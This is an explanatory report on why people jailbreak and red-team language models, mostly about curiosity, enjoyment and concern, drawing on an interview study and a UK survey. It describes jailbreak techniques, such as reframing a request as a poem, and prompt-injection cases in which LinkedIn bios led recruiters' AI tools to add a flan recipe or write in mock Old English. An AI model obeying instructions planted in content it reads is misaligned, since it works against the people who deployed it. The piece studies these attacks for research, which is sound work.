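# Why People Attack Language Models: Curiosity, Enjoyment and Concern About Harm

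## What it means to attack a language model, and what counts as a motive

Attacking a language model means writing inputs designed to make it break the rules its developer set. Some people do this for a living, but many others do it without being paid or asked, using chatbots that anyone can open in a browser. *Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025) reports interviews with 28 people who attack these systems. The main reasons they gave were curiosity, fun and, to some degree, worry about the harm that deployed models might do.

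### Language models, safeguards and attacks

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. A chatbot such as ChatGPT puts the model behind a chat window, often with filters and other software around it. A model trained on much of the internet can write a convincing scam email about as easily as a letter to a landlord, so developers add safeguards. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a safeguard broadly, as a protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm. In a chatbot, this usually means extra training that makes the model refuse certain requests, a separate filter that blocks certain text entering or leaving the model, or an instruction that the developer places before every conversation.

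A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Inie and colleagues interviewed someone who wanted instructions for raising the dead and got them by asking for a poem. This is a typical jailbreak, in which changing the form of a request gets an answer that the plain request might not.

In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions in text from an untrusted source as if its operator or user had written them. Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, put a line in his LinkedIn profile asking any language model that read it to include a recipe for flan. According to NDTV's *Job Seeker Cameron Mattis Outsmarts AI Recruiters With Flan Recipe Trick*, he then received a recruiter's message containing a job opportunity and a full recipe. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*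 (2025) that this is possible because developers combine their own instructions and outside material in a single prompt, then treat the reply as though a firm boundary separated the two. Current models enforce no such boundary. The recruiter's software gave the model Mattis's profile and the instruction to write a message as one text.

Red teaming is attacking a system without malice to find its failures. The name comes from war games, in which a red team plays the enemy and a blue team defends. In one harmless case from the same interviews, a participant wrote a model's standing instruction himself, including a rule never to reveal a certain answer, and then tried to make the model reveal it. Because he knew the answer, he could tell a real leak from something the model had made up.

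"Jailbreak" and "prompt injection" describe what somebody does to a model, while "red teaming" also describes why. A fraudster and a safety researcher can use the same jailbreak, but as Inie and colleagues define the terms, only the researcher is red teaming. An outside observer can't see malice in a transcript, so the interviewers relied on what people told them, and they concede that nobody was likely to confess a crime. They also chose the label "red teaming" themselves. When they asked participants what they called the activity, six said "prompt engineering" and four said "red teaming", while others offered "alchemy" or "spellcasting". *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, from the chip company NVIDIA, has since given much the same account, including the claim that red teaming is never malicious. It is hardly independent support, because one of the interview study's authors works at NVIDIA.

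Developers also ask models for something forbidden and see whether they refuse, but this doesn't measure how well the safeguards withstand an attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standardised test from an industry consortium, starts with unmodified prompts to get a reference level and then measures how much worse the model behaves under attack. Two systems can score about the same on the unmodified prompts and differ greatly in how easily an attacker gets past their safeguards. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested leading models with widely accessible jailbreaks in areas such as biological weapons and hacking. Some systems resisted the kinds of jailbreak it tried and others had many weaknesses, with results varying widely between providers and between subjects.

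### Why people with no technical training joined in

People had been attacking machine-learning systems for years before chatbots became popular. Christian Szegedy, Ian Goodfellow and other researchers showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier label a picture as an ostrich. Making such changes took technical skill, and so did removing a manufacturer's restrictions from a phone, which is how many people first heard the word "jailbreak". Some attacks were easy, such as disguising forbidden words to get an email past a spam filter, but little was at stake.

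That changed in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Screenshots of jailbreaks spread on Twitter and Reddit, and Inie and colleagues recount that people publicly demonstrated failures within hours of each big company's new release. They attribute the surge to the fact that both the attack and its result are ordinary writing. An attacker doesn't need to program, and anyone who can read can see whether the attack worked. Someone who sees a trick in a screenshot can retype it, change a few words and try again. One interviewee challenged his friends and family to get a model to say forbidden things.

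Inie and colleagues cite a user study by Yu and colleagues with 92 participants from different backgrounds. People without computing training or expertise in language models jailbroke the models effectively, though participants who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often.

Newcomers can easily tell when a chatbot has broken a rule, but they are much less able to judge how much it matters. Any reader can see whether a chatbot has complied with a request for a way to launder money, for example, but it takes knowledge of banking to tell whether the method would work.

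People attacked software out of curiosity and for enjoyment long before language models existed. Robert Tappan Morris, whose self-spreading program disrupted the early internet in 1988, reportedly wrote it just to see if it could be done. Many of the people who defeated copy protection on games did so as an unpaid hobby.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation

Psychologists' standard way of sorting reasons like these comes from self-determination theory, Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's theory of human motivation. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (Ryan and Deci, 2000) defines intrinsic motivation as doing something because it is inherently interesting or enjoyable, and extrinsic motivation as doing something because it leads to a separable outcome, meaning a result distinct from the activity itself, such as money, a grade or somebody's approval.

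The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation grew out of a difficulty for behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by its rewards. Experimenters kept finding animals that explored and played without being rewarded. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), an essay on Deci's early experiments, counts behaviour that comes from interest, enjoyment or curiosity as intrinsically motivated. Curiosity and fun clearly fit this description. Inie and colleagues also list concern about harm as intrinsic, though it is harder to classify.

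People can act willingly on extrinsic motives. In Ryan and Deci's example, a student who does her homework only because she fears her parents' punishment is extrinsically motivated. So is a student who does it willingly because she believes it will help in her chosen career, since she too is working for the sake of something other than the work. The students differ in autonomy, the degree to which each endorses the reason as her own. People who attack models vary in the same way. An employee may test a chatbot because the contract requires it. Someone else may keep going until two in the morning because it would be humiliating to give up on a filter that everyone else in the group chat has beaten. Ryan and Deci call this introjection, a pressure that is internal but still feels controlling. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees, who said he wanted somebody to hire him to attack models,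 is close to the willing student.

Ryan and Deci also stress that intrinsic motivation exists in the relation between a person and an activity. The same puzzle can absorb one person and bore another. Jailbreaking can therefore be called intrinsically or extrinsically motivated only with respect to a particular person doing it.

Researchers usually distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic motivation in one of two ways. In the "free choice" method, an experimenter gives people a task, tells them that the work on it is over, and leaves them alone in a room with the task and some distractions. The longer they return to the task with no reward on offer, the stronger the experimenter takes their intrinsic motivation to be. The other method is to ask people how interesting and enjoyable they found the task. What is known about the motives of people who attack models comes mostly from asking them. Most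 of Inie and colleagues' interviewees attacked models on their own time, which is a little like free choice, except that nobody could remove the chance of a reward such as a viral post.

### Motive, goal and intention

Inie and colleagues distinguish between goals and motives, although the words are nearly interchangeable in everyday speech. They define a goal as a future event that a person can work towards and measure, and a motivation as the accumulation of past experiences that drives a person to want a specific goal. "Get the model to describe a way of evading tax" is a goal, because the person can check whether the model has produced the description. The motivation for it may be a lifetime of liking puzzles, or the memory of a company boasting that its product was safe.

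Defining motivation by the past is useful because it separates why someone attempted an attack from whether the attack succeeded. The definition can seem odd at first, since people usually explain their actions by what they hope will happen next. But even a worry about what models will do in five years has causes in the past.

The same separation appears in another study. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), based on interviews with people who study red teaming, reports that participants shared the immediate goal of eliciting problematic behaviour from models but had quite different reasons for doing so. Some had watched users get round safeguards and post the conversations online, and wanted to study that. One was checking models against the requirements of the European Union's AI Act. Others had become interested through competitions.

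Two LinkedIn profiles are a smaller example. Mattis said he had not expected his flan trick to work. Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio* describes a software developer, tmuxvim, who used the same method out of irritation with recruiters' spam and to have some fun with it. The bots began writing in mock Old English and addressing tmuxvim as "My Lord". An engineer would classify both profiles as the same kind of attack.

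In their list of harms, Inie and colleagues also separate intentional from non-intentional outcomes by whether the user was deliberately trying to produce harmful content. One participant was testing a counselling chatbot with some ordinary problems, and it told him he should probably kill himself, which he had not been trying to make it say. Someone who has spent twenty turns goading a model into an insult is unlikely to be shocked when it comes. Intention often affects how bad the outcome is, but not always, because a model that gives away private information after twenty turns of pressure still endangers whoever the information is about.

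Deliberately seeking harmful text is different from wanting to cause harm. Red teamers routinely try to elicit harmful text without wanting anyone to be harmed, so saying that someone "intended" a harmful output doesn't establish their motive.

### Three people and one answer

Suppose a company offers a chatbot that helps people fill in their tax returns and has safeguards against advising on fraud. A librarian, a student and a bookkeeper each get it to explain how to hide income from the tax office, using the same wording and receiving the same paragraph in reply. The librarian wanted to see whether the chatbot would answer, the student wanted a laugh, and the bookkeeper wants to warn the company.

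The librarian, the student and the bookkeeper will probably stop at different points. These attacks have no natural end, and Inie and colleagues observe that people stop when the output is "good enough", a standard that depends on their motives and goals. The librarian can stop at the first clear answer, unless it raises another question. The student may find the paragraph dull and keep going until the chatbot explains tax fraud in the voice of a pirate. The bookkeeper has the most left to do, because the company will want to know whether the failure happens every time or once in fifty tries, and how much coaxing it takes. NVIDIA generally treats a harm that appears after a single sentence as more worrying than one that requires a long manipulation.

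A refusal would also mean something different to each of them. It would answer the librarian's question. The student might enjoy a pompous refusal more than the fraud. The bookkeeper would have no failure to report, though the company might be glad to hear that the model refused.

The librarian has no particular reason to keep records. The student takes a screenshot of the funniest version, which leaves out the eleven failed attempts. A useful warning needs the whole exchange, the date and the model version, because developers constantly update models and a prompt that works today may soon stop working. Good records seem to be rare whatever the motive. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed had no organised way of keeping track of their prompts or the replies, and many thought they should have one.

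The bookkeeper tells the company first and gives it time to repair the fault before anyone else hears, which security researchers call coordinated disclosure. The student posts the screenshot, so the company may find out at the same time as everyone who wants to copy the trick. The librarian might mention it at dinner. Although the librarian found the same fault as the bookkeeper, the librarian is barely red teaming by Inie and colleagues' broad definition, which includes sharing results with peers for the benefit of model development and public knowledge.

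The same person can be motivated by curiosity, enjoyment and concern about harm. One interview participant called the technology probably the most interesting thing to have come along, was delighted by a silly story he had got a model to tell, and felt strongly that developers must hear about prompt injection because it makes some applications unsafe to build.

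## How the motives were studied

Most of the direct evidence on why people attack language models comes from two studies. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 enthusiasts for about an hour each in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. Most were already active in the online jailbreaking scene. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed hundreds of ordinary chatbot users in the United Kingdom in June and July 2024. The survey had only a handful of multiple-choice questions on the subject, so it provides very little detail about each person.

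### Finding and interviewing 28 people

Inie and colleagues began with purposive sampling, choosing people for their knowledge of the subject. They first wrote to the most active participants in online discussions and demonstrations of jailbreaking. They then used snowball sampling, asking each interviewee at the end of the call who else they should interview. They considered 28 people enough because the later interviews were adding little to their categories, which qualitative researchers call saturation.

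The participants' job titles included game designer, artist, penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems with the owner's permission) and "inventory at a weed farm". Their employers included Microsoft, Google and several universities. Some attacked models for a living, although formal red teams for language models barely existed at the time. Nearly all the participants were men, and half had a postgraduate degree.

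Snowball sampling tends to stay within one circle of acquaintances, and this circle was small. One participant said the active scene was at most a dozen people on Twitter, who kept ending up in the same group chats and playing with each other's ideas. Saturation in such a group may only mean that the interviewers had heard that group's reasons.

The researchers interviewed participants by video call and recorded 1,603 minutes in total, an average of 57 minutes per interview. They didn't tell participants the study's aim until the end. After the first interview, they began asking participants to attack a model live while explaining their thinking, because concrete examples made the conversation much more productive. This is a good way to learn how someone attacks a model, but it helps less with why, since researchers still have to rely on what the person says to learn the motive.

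The interview guide in Inie and colleagues' preprint includes a general question about why participants attacked models and a later one about "external" motivating factors. Rewards were therefore the only motive with a separate question. Participants raised curiosity, fun and concern in answer to general questions, which makes it more telling that these motives came up so often. The conversations may have brought harm to mind, though, because the guide suggests getting a model to give a drug recipe, leak a home address or be sexist, and it ends with a question about what effect this kind of knowledge might have on others.

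### From 265 tags to five traits

Grounded theory is a method for building an explanation from what participants say, instead of starting with a hypothesis and testing it. Researchers begin their analysis with the first interview and use what they find to guide the later ones. The method suited the study of an activity that did not yet have an agreed name.

In the first step, open coding, researchers read the transcripts and attach short labels, or tags, to passages. Inie and Derczynski tagged three interviews together, then invited one of those interviewees to join the analysis because they valued his knowledge of the societal side of the subject. He was evidently Stray, the study's third author, whom the preprint credits with coding but not interviewing and also thanks as a participant. The three divided ten more interviews among themselves, tagged another two together and compared their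 readings. Inie tagged the remaining 13 alone. They ended up with 265 different tags on more than 2,000 passages. An insider can catch jokes and references that outsiders miss, but his involvement also meant that one of the people being studied helped decide what the group's motives were.

In axial coding, researchers group the tags and work out how the groups relate. Inie and colleagues ended up with 16 groups and a set of leftover tags. The motivation group held tags such as curiosity, challenge, limit-testing, popularity, flow and play. Worries about harm were in a separate group called "concerns", along with corporate reputation, information leaks and the consequences of *not* attacking models. Concern became one of the three intrinsic motivations only in the finished theory. Someone can worry about information leaks without that being why they attack models, and the list of tags doesn't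 show how often such worries were also motives. The evidence that people attack models out of concern is therefore somewhat weaker than the evidence that they do it for fun.

In the last step, selective coding, the researchers went back over the tags, groups and interviews and settled the final categories. They classed motivations and goals as "causal conditions" of red teaming, a standard term in grounded theory that doesn't mean anyone tested whether a motive causes an attack.

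The core of the theory is a definition of the activity by five traits:

- It is limit-seeking: people try to get from a model what its creators did not want it to produce.
- It is non-malicious.
- It is manual, with people writing the prompts instead of running a program that generates them.
- It is a team effort, because even people working alone borrow and build on prompts that others have shared.
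- It takes an "alchemist mindset", a willingness to mix things together without knowing why the mixture works.

At least three of these traits partly reflect how the researchers set up the study. They chose to study manual attacks, and they found people who swap prompts because they recruited from forums where people do that. Non-malice is the trait that matters most for a study of motives. In an early draft, Inie and colleagues called it "vanilla attacks" and wrote that nothing in their long, frank conversations suggested an interest in breaking the law. In the published version they added the words "according to themselves". They also argue that an attack kept secret would not count as red teaming. The study would therefore have missed a fraudster with a private jailbreak, because the recruiters would not have found him and the definition would have excluded him. So the study can't show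 that most people who attack language models mean no harm.

### Why there are no percentages

Inie and colleagues mostly use words rather than numbers to report what their 28 participants felt. "Most" means more than 14 people, "many" or "several" means 7 to 13, "some" means 4 to 6 and "few" means 2 or 3. They report that most participants (at least 15) attacked models simply for fun, and that many (7 to 13) were also motivated by concern. They are vaguer about curiosity, which they say drives "a lot of" the activity. After the interviewers asked about external motives, many participants mentioned social credit, such as engagement on social media. Some had professional reasons.

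They give two reasons for the vagueness. First, an interviewer knows only what people expressed, and someone who never mentioned curiosity may still have been curious. Second, they wanted to map the activity, and for that purpose something only one person does is as interesting as something everybody does. Dolan (2025), in *LLM red teamers*, quotes Inie as arguing that measurement is useless "until you know what to measure".

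A more basic reason to distrust a percentage here is that the researchers did not choose the 28 interviewees at random from any larger group. Fifteen out of 28 is 54%, but that figure would describe only the people they interviewed.

### What the UK survey asked

Grosse and Ebert asked regular chatbot users about risky habits, including uploading files from strangers, sharing passwords and jailbreaking, to find out how common they were. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and offered 75 pence for a questionnaire meant to take five minutes.

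| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| UK adults screened, selected to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity | 3,270 |
| Used a chatbot at least once a week | 1,166 |
| Completed the main questionnaire | 1,043 |
| Remained after quality checks | 906 |
| Remembered a chatbot refusing a request | 351 |
| Had tried to get the refused output | 231 |

The quality checks removed people who failed a control question, rushed through, or turned out not to use chatbots after all.

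Grosse and Ebert suspected that many people jailbreak without knowing the word, so they left it out of the questions. They asked participants whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused to answer a question or do a task. They then asked those who said yes whether they had ever tried to make it produce something it had refused at first. 114 people had tried once and 117 several times.

The paper gives the share of jailbreakers as a fourth, 27% or 28% in different places. The 231 jailbreakers are about 25% of all 906 regular users, and about 28% of the 834 whose answers to the refusal question appear in the results. About two thirds of the 351 people who remembered a refusal had tried to get past one, a more striking figure that the paper doesn't give.

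### The counts for each motive

The 231 people who had tried could then tick one or more of three reasons, or write in their own. Of these, 129 (56%) ticked exploring the chatbot's capabilities or boundaries, 121 (52%) ticked fun or entertainment, and 120 (52%) ticked obtaining the desired information. The shares add up to more than 100% because 65 people ticked two reasons and 38 ticked all three.

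Grosse and Ebert write that 191 people had a single motive, but their own counts give only 126. They seem to have subtracted the 38 people who ticked all three reasons from the 229 who ticked at least one, but not the 65 who ticked two. Their breakdown of the 191 has the same error, so the published figures don't show how many people's only motive was fun.

Grosse and Ebert started with two motives and added a third, testing boundaries, because volunteers who tried an early version of the questionnaire suggested it. It became the most popular answer. Nobody seems to have suggested concern about harm, and it was not on the list. Respondents could have written it under "Other", but only two people gave additional reasons. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and the other felt that the chatbot had misread a harmless request. The survey can't measure how common concern is, because people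 filling in a five-minute questionnaire seldom write in a reason when a listed answer fits well enough.

### Why the results differ

Most interviewees cited fun, while the survey found three motives about equally common. These results differ less than they appear to, because "most" in the interview study means more than half, and each of the three motives passes that mark in the survey. Fun was about as common in the survey as the interviews would suggest. The studies do differ on whether people wanted the information the chatbot had refused. About half of the survey's jailbreakers did, but Inie and colleagues included no such motive in their final theory, although they had a tag for wanting answers.

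Much of this probably comes from what each study counted. Grosse and Ebert define jailbreaking as any attempt to overcome a system's built-in limitations. If a man asks a chatbot how to poison the rats in his shed, gets a refusal, and asks again more politely, he counts as a jailbreaker in their survey, but nobody would have invited him to an interview about hacking language models. Some of the reported refusals may not have been refusals, since 47 people said they had noticed one because the chatbot returned an error. Grosse and Ebert acknowledge this and wonder whether "exploring a new technology" might better describe most cases.

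The order of the questions biased the answers in the same direction. Only people who remembered a refusal were asked about getting past one, so everyone who reached the question on motives had asked for something and not received it. Unsurprisingly, many of them still wanted it. Somebody who opens every conversation with a jailbreak, and so never sees a refusal, would not have been asked about motives.

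The two groups of people were also very different. The interviewers found their first participants through public posts, and people post results that are funny or impressive. The man with the rats has no reason to post about them on Twitter. Recruiting this way therefore favours people who attack models for fun and people who want an audience.

The survey also offers weak evidence against expertise as an explanation. People who rated themselves as more skilled with chatbots were more likely to have tried to get past a refusal, but their motives did not differ detectably from those of other users. Motives also did not vary with how long people had been using chatbots. The evidence is weak because someone on Prolific who rates their chatbot skills "very high" may have little in common with someone whose jailbreaks circulate among security researchers.

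The form of the question also matters. Survey respondents could easily tick more than one box, and 103 did, whereas interviewees had to think of a motive before mentioning it. The studies also classify the same remark differently. "I wanted to see how far it would go" would count as a motive in the survey, but the interview study treats limit-seeking as part of what red teaming is.

The year and a half between the studies may also have affected the results. In December 2022 a chatbot that could hold a conversation was a novelty, and playing with it was an obvious thing to do. By the summer of 2024 about a third of UK adults in the survey's screening sample used one every week, and those who used one in their free time did so mainly to look things up. More people wanted something from a chatbot, so a refusal may have been more likely to get in the way. The studies differ in so many other respects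 that there is no way to tell how much the date contributed.

### Taking people's word for it

Both studies depend on people reporting their own motives accurately. But people forget why they did something or come up with a reason afterwards, and they may prefer a reason that sounds good, such as curiosity or concern for the public, to one that sounds worse, such as wanting attention.

A footnote in the interview study shows this happening. One participant talked about subjugating the models, then later in the interview asked not to be singled out for saying so. Inie and colleagues removed even his participant number from the quotation. Others may have edited themselves before speaking. The interviewers also offered to thank people by name, and the preprint's acknowledgements list 26 participants. The study identifies quotations by number rather than name, but in a scene this small, participants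 could reasonably expect friends to recognise their phrasing.

Grosse and Ebert used an anonymous questionnaire because it gives people less reason to make themselves look good, but they warn that self-reports may still be inaccurate. They did not observe what people typed because they thought this would be too intrusive. They suggest that researchers could check self-reports against public collections of chatbot conversations.

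Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *RICoTA*, built a set of 609 prompts from conversations of this kind, which users had held with a social chatbot and posted on a Korean forum similar to Reddit. They proposed using the prompts to see whether language models could identify what the users were testing for. Transcripts record what users typed without relying on their memory but, as with the tax chatbot, people can type the same words for quite different reasons. The conversations also come from people who chose to post them, so, like the interviews, they are biased towards what people want to share.

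Later interview studies have mostly looked at different groups. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with red teamers in industry and academia about how they test, how they react to harmful content and how their organisations support them. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* draws on interviews with 22 people who make or reuse red-teaming datasets. Both are useful for understanding red teaming as work, but neither repeats the 2022 interviews with people who mostly did it in their free time.

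Inie told Dolan that the general theory had held up well between the interviews and publication, even though individual prompts had stopped working. In the paper, she and her co-authors point out that other researchers' later lists of jailbreaking techniques largely overlap with theirs. This is good evidence for their account of *how* people attack models, but not of why, since the techniques could stay the same while the people using them, and their reasons, changed completely. Nobody appears to have repeated the interviews with volunteers from 2025 or 2026, or to have included concern about harm among the answers in a survey like the British one.

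## Curiosity about what a model will do

Curiosity can mean wanting to know one particular thing, such as whether a chatbot will explain how to pick a lock, or being bored and wanting to see something new. Either can lead a person to type odd requests into a chatbot, but the two should end differently because only the first involves a question with an answer.

### Wanting an answer and wanting novelty

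The psychologist Berlyne (1970) distinguishes between specific and diversive exploration in *Curiosidad y exploracion*, the Spanish version of his 1966 *Science* article. In specific exploration, a person or animal is uneasy for lack of some information and looks for a source that will supply it. Berlyne uses the word "curiosity" only for that unease. He thinks diversive exploration, in which any source will do if it offers about the right amount of novelty, surprise or complexity, has nothing to do with curiosity.

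He and his colleagues used blurred pictures to test the idea of unease. People could press a key to replace a blurred picture with a sharp one. In preliminary results, they were more likely to press it for a sharp version of the same picture than for a sharp picture of something else. This suggests they wanted to know what the blurred thing was, and didn't just want something better to look at.

Other psychologists call both kinds of exploration curiosity, as Berlyne had done earlier. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, point out that the field has no agreed definition of the term, and they prefer to work without one. Berlyne's narrow use is more helpful for understanding testers because it leads to a prediction about when they stop.

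Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, describes curiosity as a kind of deprivation that people feel when they notice a gap in what they know or understand. It works much like hunger, except that a little information makes people more curious before enough of it satisfies them. Loewenstein wanted to explain why curiosity is intense, passes quickly, goes with impulsiveness and often ends in disappointment, all of which earlier theorists had neglected.

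People seek out curiosity even though it can feel unpleasant. Noordewier and van Dijk (2020), in *Deprivation and discovery motives determine how it feels to be curious*, suggest that curious people want both to fill a gap in their knowledge and to discover something, and that curiosity is pleasant when the desire to discover is stronger. They describe a study in which participants became curious about the contents of a video. Those who did not expect to find out soon felt worse than those who expected a quick answer. A chatbot replies in seconds, so being curious about one should usually be pleasant.

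### When a tester should start and stop

If Loewenstein is right, people start testing a model when they notice something specific they don't know about it, which requires knowing a little already. Kidd and Hayden describe an experiment by Kang and colleagues in which people were most curious about trivia questions when they had some idea of the answer but weren't confident, and least curious when they had no clue or were almost certain. A screenshot of a jailbreak therefore tempts people to try it, because they can see that the trick worked on somebody else's chatbot but don't know whether it will still work on their own.

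Berlyne reports something similar from experiments with literary quotations. Participants saw a quotation and two or three possible authors, each with a number that supposedly showed how many of 100 schoolteachers had picked that author. They were more curious with three authors than with two, and more curious the more evenly the teachers' votes were split. Both changes increase uncertainty as information theory measures it:

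$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of each possible answer, and the result is in bits. Someone who gives a jailbreak a 50% chance of working has 1 bit of uncertainty. Someone who is 99% sure the model will refuse has about 0.08 bits, and probably won't bother trying. The formula doesn't work for complete beginners. It gives them the highest score, but people with no clue were among the least curious in the trivia experiment. Berlyne also mentions signs that people search less when their uncertainty is very high.

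A curious tester will probably stop once they have an answer. Because curiosity passes quickly, they may also stop before then if they are interrupted.

Berlyne notes that people and animals look for novelty much more after several hours in monotonous surroundings, so boredom should be enough to start the search, even without a question to answer. No single reply can end the search, but it should fade as the replies start to seem alike or when something newer turns up.

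When a tester wants to know whether a model will do something, compliance settles the question, but a refusal shows only that the model refused that wording on that occasion. Trivia questions don't have this asymmetry. After a refusal, the tester can easily go from wondering whether the model would do it to wondering whether they could get it to. A refusal that gives away half the answer may make them even more likely to keep trying, since Noordewier and van Dijk report that people are more curious when the gap in their knowledge is smaller. A curious tester might therefore keep trying for an hour, then stop within a minute of succeeding.

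### Four kinds of curiosity in the interviews

The interviewee who wanted somebody to hire him, P07 in Inie and colleagues' study, described a similar experience. He would think of a question such as "would it do this?" and then fall into "a sort of a trance state of trial and error", trying variations. He could get trapped for an hour or two on something he hadn't really meant to try.

The question he started with is a clear case of specific curiosity, but what happened next is harder to classify. Each reply may have raised a new question that drew him away from the first. Or he may have forgotten the question and become absorbed in the activity itself, which is closer to enjoyment. Knowing what made him stop would help most in classifying his motive, but the quotation doesn't include it.

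P13, who got his instructions for raising the dead by asking for a poem, was curious about ethical questions that no prompt could settle. He said he had never in his career come across anything in "such a gray area in terms of ethics, morality". Berlyne calls the wish for lasting knowledge epistemic curiosity, and thinks it comes from a clash between ideas or attitudes that a person can't reconcile. P13's remark fits this well if he admired the models' abilities and was also uneasy about them. Attacking a model gives someone like him examples to think about. He has no obvious point at which to stop, though he might spend much of his time thinking rather than prompting, since Berlyne counts thinking as a way of satisfying this curiosity.

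P27 said he was "also trying to figure out how this affects me", which Inie and colleagues treat as a more serious, existential kind of curiosity. But Nautilus' *Curiosity Depends on What You Already Know* (2016) quotes Loewenstein as saying that curiosity, by definition, is about information that "confers no extrinsic benefit". If P27 wanted to know whether a model could do his job, the answer would have been useful to him, and by that definition he was doing practical research rather than being curious. His remark is too short to show whether that was his reason, but Kidd and Hayden would count him as curious either way, because they define curiosity loosely as a drive for information, whatever its purpose.

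Some participants tested a model's limits as part of making art, exploring the models and their output as a new medium. This is the closest of the four to Berlyne's diversive exploration, which he associates with the arts and entertainment, although he adds that curiosity also plays a part in art. An artist can be pleased with a reply even if it answers no question. They would probably stop when they have a piece they like, or when the medium no longer surprises them.

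### Why language models make people curious

The same prompt can produce different replies because chatbots normally choose each next word partly at random. Many have a button that generates a new reply to the same prompt. P16 described people who press it repeatedly, get toxic output 12 times out of 100 and announce that the model is "12% toxic". That rate applies only to that prompt, and another might give 0% or 90%. The variation between replies is why a model holds people's interest for longer than a vending machine does. Someone who knows that a prompt produces toxic output 12% of the time still has about half a bit of uncertainty about whether the next reply will be toxic.

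It is also hard to find out what a model will do except by trying. People can read an ordinary program's manual or, sometimes, its code, but no manual lists everything a chatbot will agree to write. Inie and colleagues call the models "black boxes" and observe that people make sense of them from their output. Even an answer found this way may not last, because each new release can behave differently. P28 was surprised to hear that the classic form of prompt injection didn't seem to work at all on Anthropic's model.

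Trying a prompt also takes almost no effort. Shin and Kim (2019), in *Homo Curious*, argue that people decide whether to look for information by weighing their chance of getting it against what they must give up for it. People in the trivia experiment were willing to pay for answers that they could have had free afterwards. Typing a sentence to a chatbot can take less effort than deciding whether the question is worth asking. The time can still add up, though. Apart from the professionals, most of the interviewees estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, and occasionally a whole day if they planned to write about it.

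### Experimenting without a theory

Inie and colleagues based their label "alchemist mindset" on how participants described themselves. P19 liked calling prompts "spells" and models "demons", a habit he traced to group chats on Twitter and to a joke that machine learning is more like alchemy than science. He said that people throw things at a wall and see what sticks. He described having something more like a "pile of powders and potions" than a toolbox, because people know what a tool does. P07 said that it felt like "hacking at something with a machete". Another participant, asked what the activity was called, offered a picture of a skull-faced figure in a futuristic suit, smoking a cigarette and moving shapes on a wall without touching them.

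P19 also thought that talking about magic kept him honest, because someone who says "it's just magic" is less likely to believe his own hype about what the models can do or why a trick worked.

Working without a theory still involves a kind of reasoning. Inie and colleagues draw on Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think while they work. He argued that a single experiment can at once be a way of seeing what happens, an attempt to get a result and a test of a hunch. With his poem, for example, P13 could see how the model would handle an odd request, try to get the instructions he wanted, and test a hunch that the form of a request matters.

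People stay curious partly because they have no theory of why an attack works. A theory would let them rule out most variations without trying them. Someone who doesn't know why the poem worked can't say whether a recipe or a limerick would work too, so every variation is a new question. However, the answers are of little general use, because each applies only to the combination that produced it.

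Some participants worked differently. P14 said he had a fair amount of intuition about what a model could do and could quickly judge which techniques would work. P09 described a grid, with lines of attack along one side and attributes such as race and gender along the other, that would show where a model was most likely to fail.

### Does the person stop once they know?

Curiosity and enjoyment are easy to confuse, because finding things out is often fun. One way to tell them apart is to see whether the person stops once they know the answer. In a precedent for this test, Berlyne showed people two patterns, one more complex than the other, and asked which they wanted to see again. They tended to choose the complex one if they had looked for a second or less, and the simpler one if they had looked for three seconds or more. His explanation was that people were still curious about the complex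 pattern after a short look, but a longer look satisfied their curiosity, so they chose the pattern they liked more. In related experiments, people tended to rate the patterns that drew specific exploration as "interesting" and those that drew diversive exploration as "pleasing".

By the same reasoning, a tester who is only curious should lose interest in a trick soon after it works and may move on to a new question, while one who enjoys the trick will want to do it again. Repeating a trick that already works therefore counts against curiosity, unless the tester has some other reason to continue, such as pay.

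P13's fight scene is a hard case. He wanted a model to write a fight between Tom Bombadil, the singing woodsman from *The Lord of the Rings*, and Drax, presumably the Marvel character, but he didn't get one. He then asked for a story in which the two sat down in the woods and discussed their inner feelings, and ended up having them give each other manly hugs. He found this "incredibly funny" and more entertaining than the fight would have been.

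If he wanted to know whether the model would write the fight, he kept going after he had an answer of sorts, so the test points to enjoyment. He may have had a new question about what the model would do with Drax's feelings, but the hugs make this less likely, because by then he was adding to a story he already liked. He may well have started out curious, but by the end he was mostly having fun.

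P24's case is even harder to classify. He had tried "a number of ways, a number of times" to get a model to explain how to turn the world into paper clips, a reference to a well-known thought experiment about an AI that converts everything into them. He usually started with a modest question about increasing his own supply, then asked for more and more. He already knew that this could work, so he seems to have gone back to it for enjoyment, and Inie and colleagues list it among the games that participants played. But one success with a partly random system doesn't show that a method is reliable, and the fact that he tried several ways suggests that he was still finding something out. We can't use the test to settle his case unless we know what he would have done if every route had worked every time.

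### Stopping at the first answer

A tester who stops at the first answer can easily miss a problem that appears only some of the time. Suppose a prompt produces toxic output 12 times in 100, as in P16's example. Someone who tries it once will miss the problem 88% of the time. Few people are still curious after ten harmless replies, but if the replies are independent, ten tries will still miss it about 28% of the time ($0.88^{10} \approx 0.28$). It takes 24 tries to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

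An early success can be just as misleading. A tester who stops after one, as the librarian did with the tax chatbot, doesn't learn how often the model fails that way.

Rechecking old failures is even less interesting to a curious person. A developer needs to know that a repaired fault is still repaired after an update. But a tester who is 99% sure the repair still works has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty left, and will probably try something else.

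## Enjoyment, play and what turns it into strain

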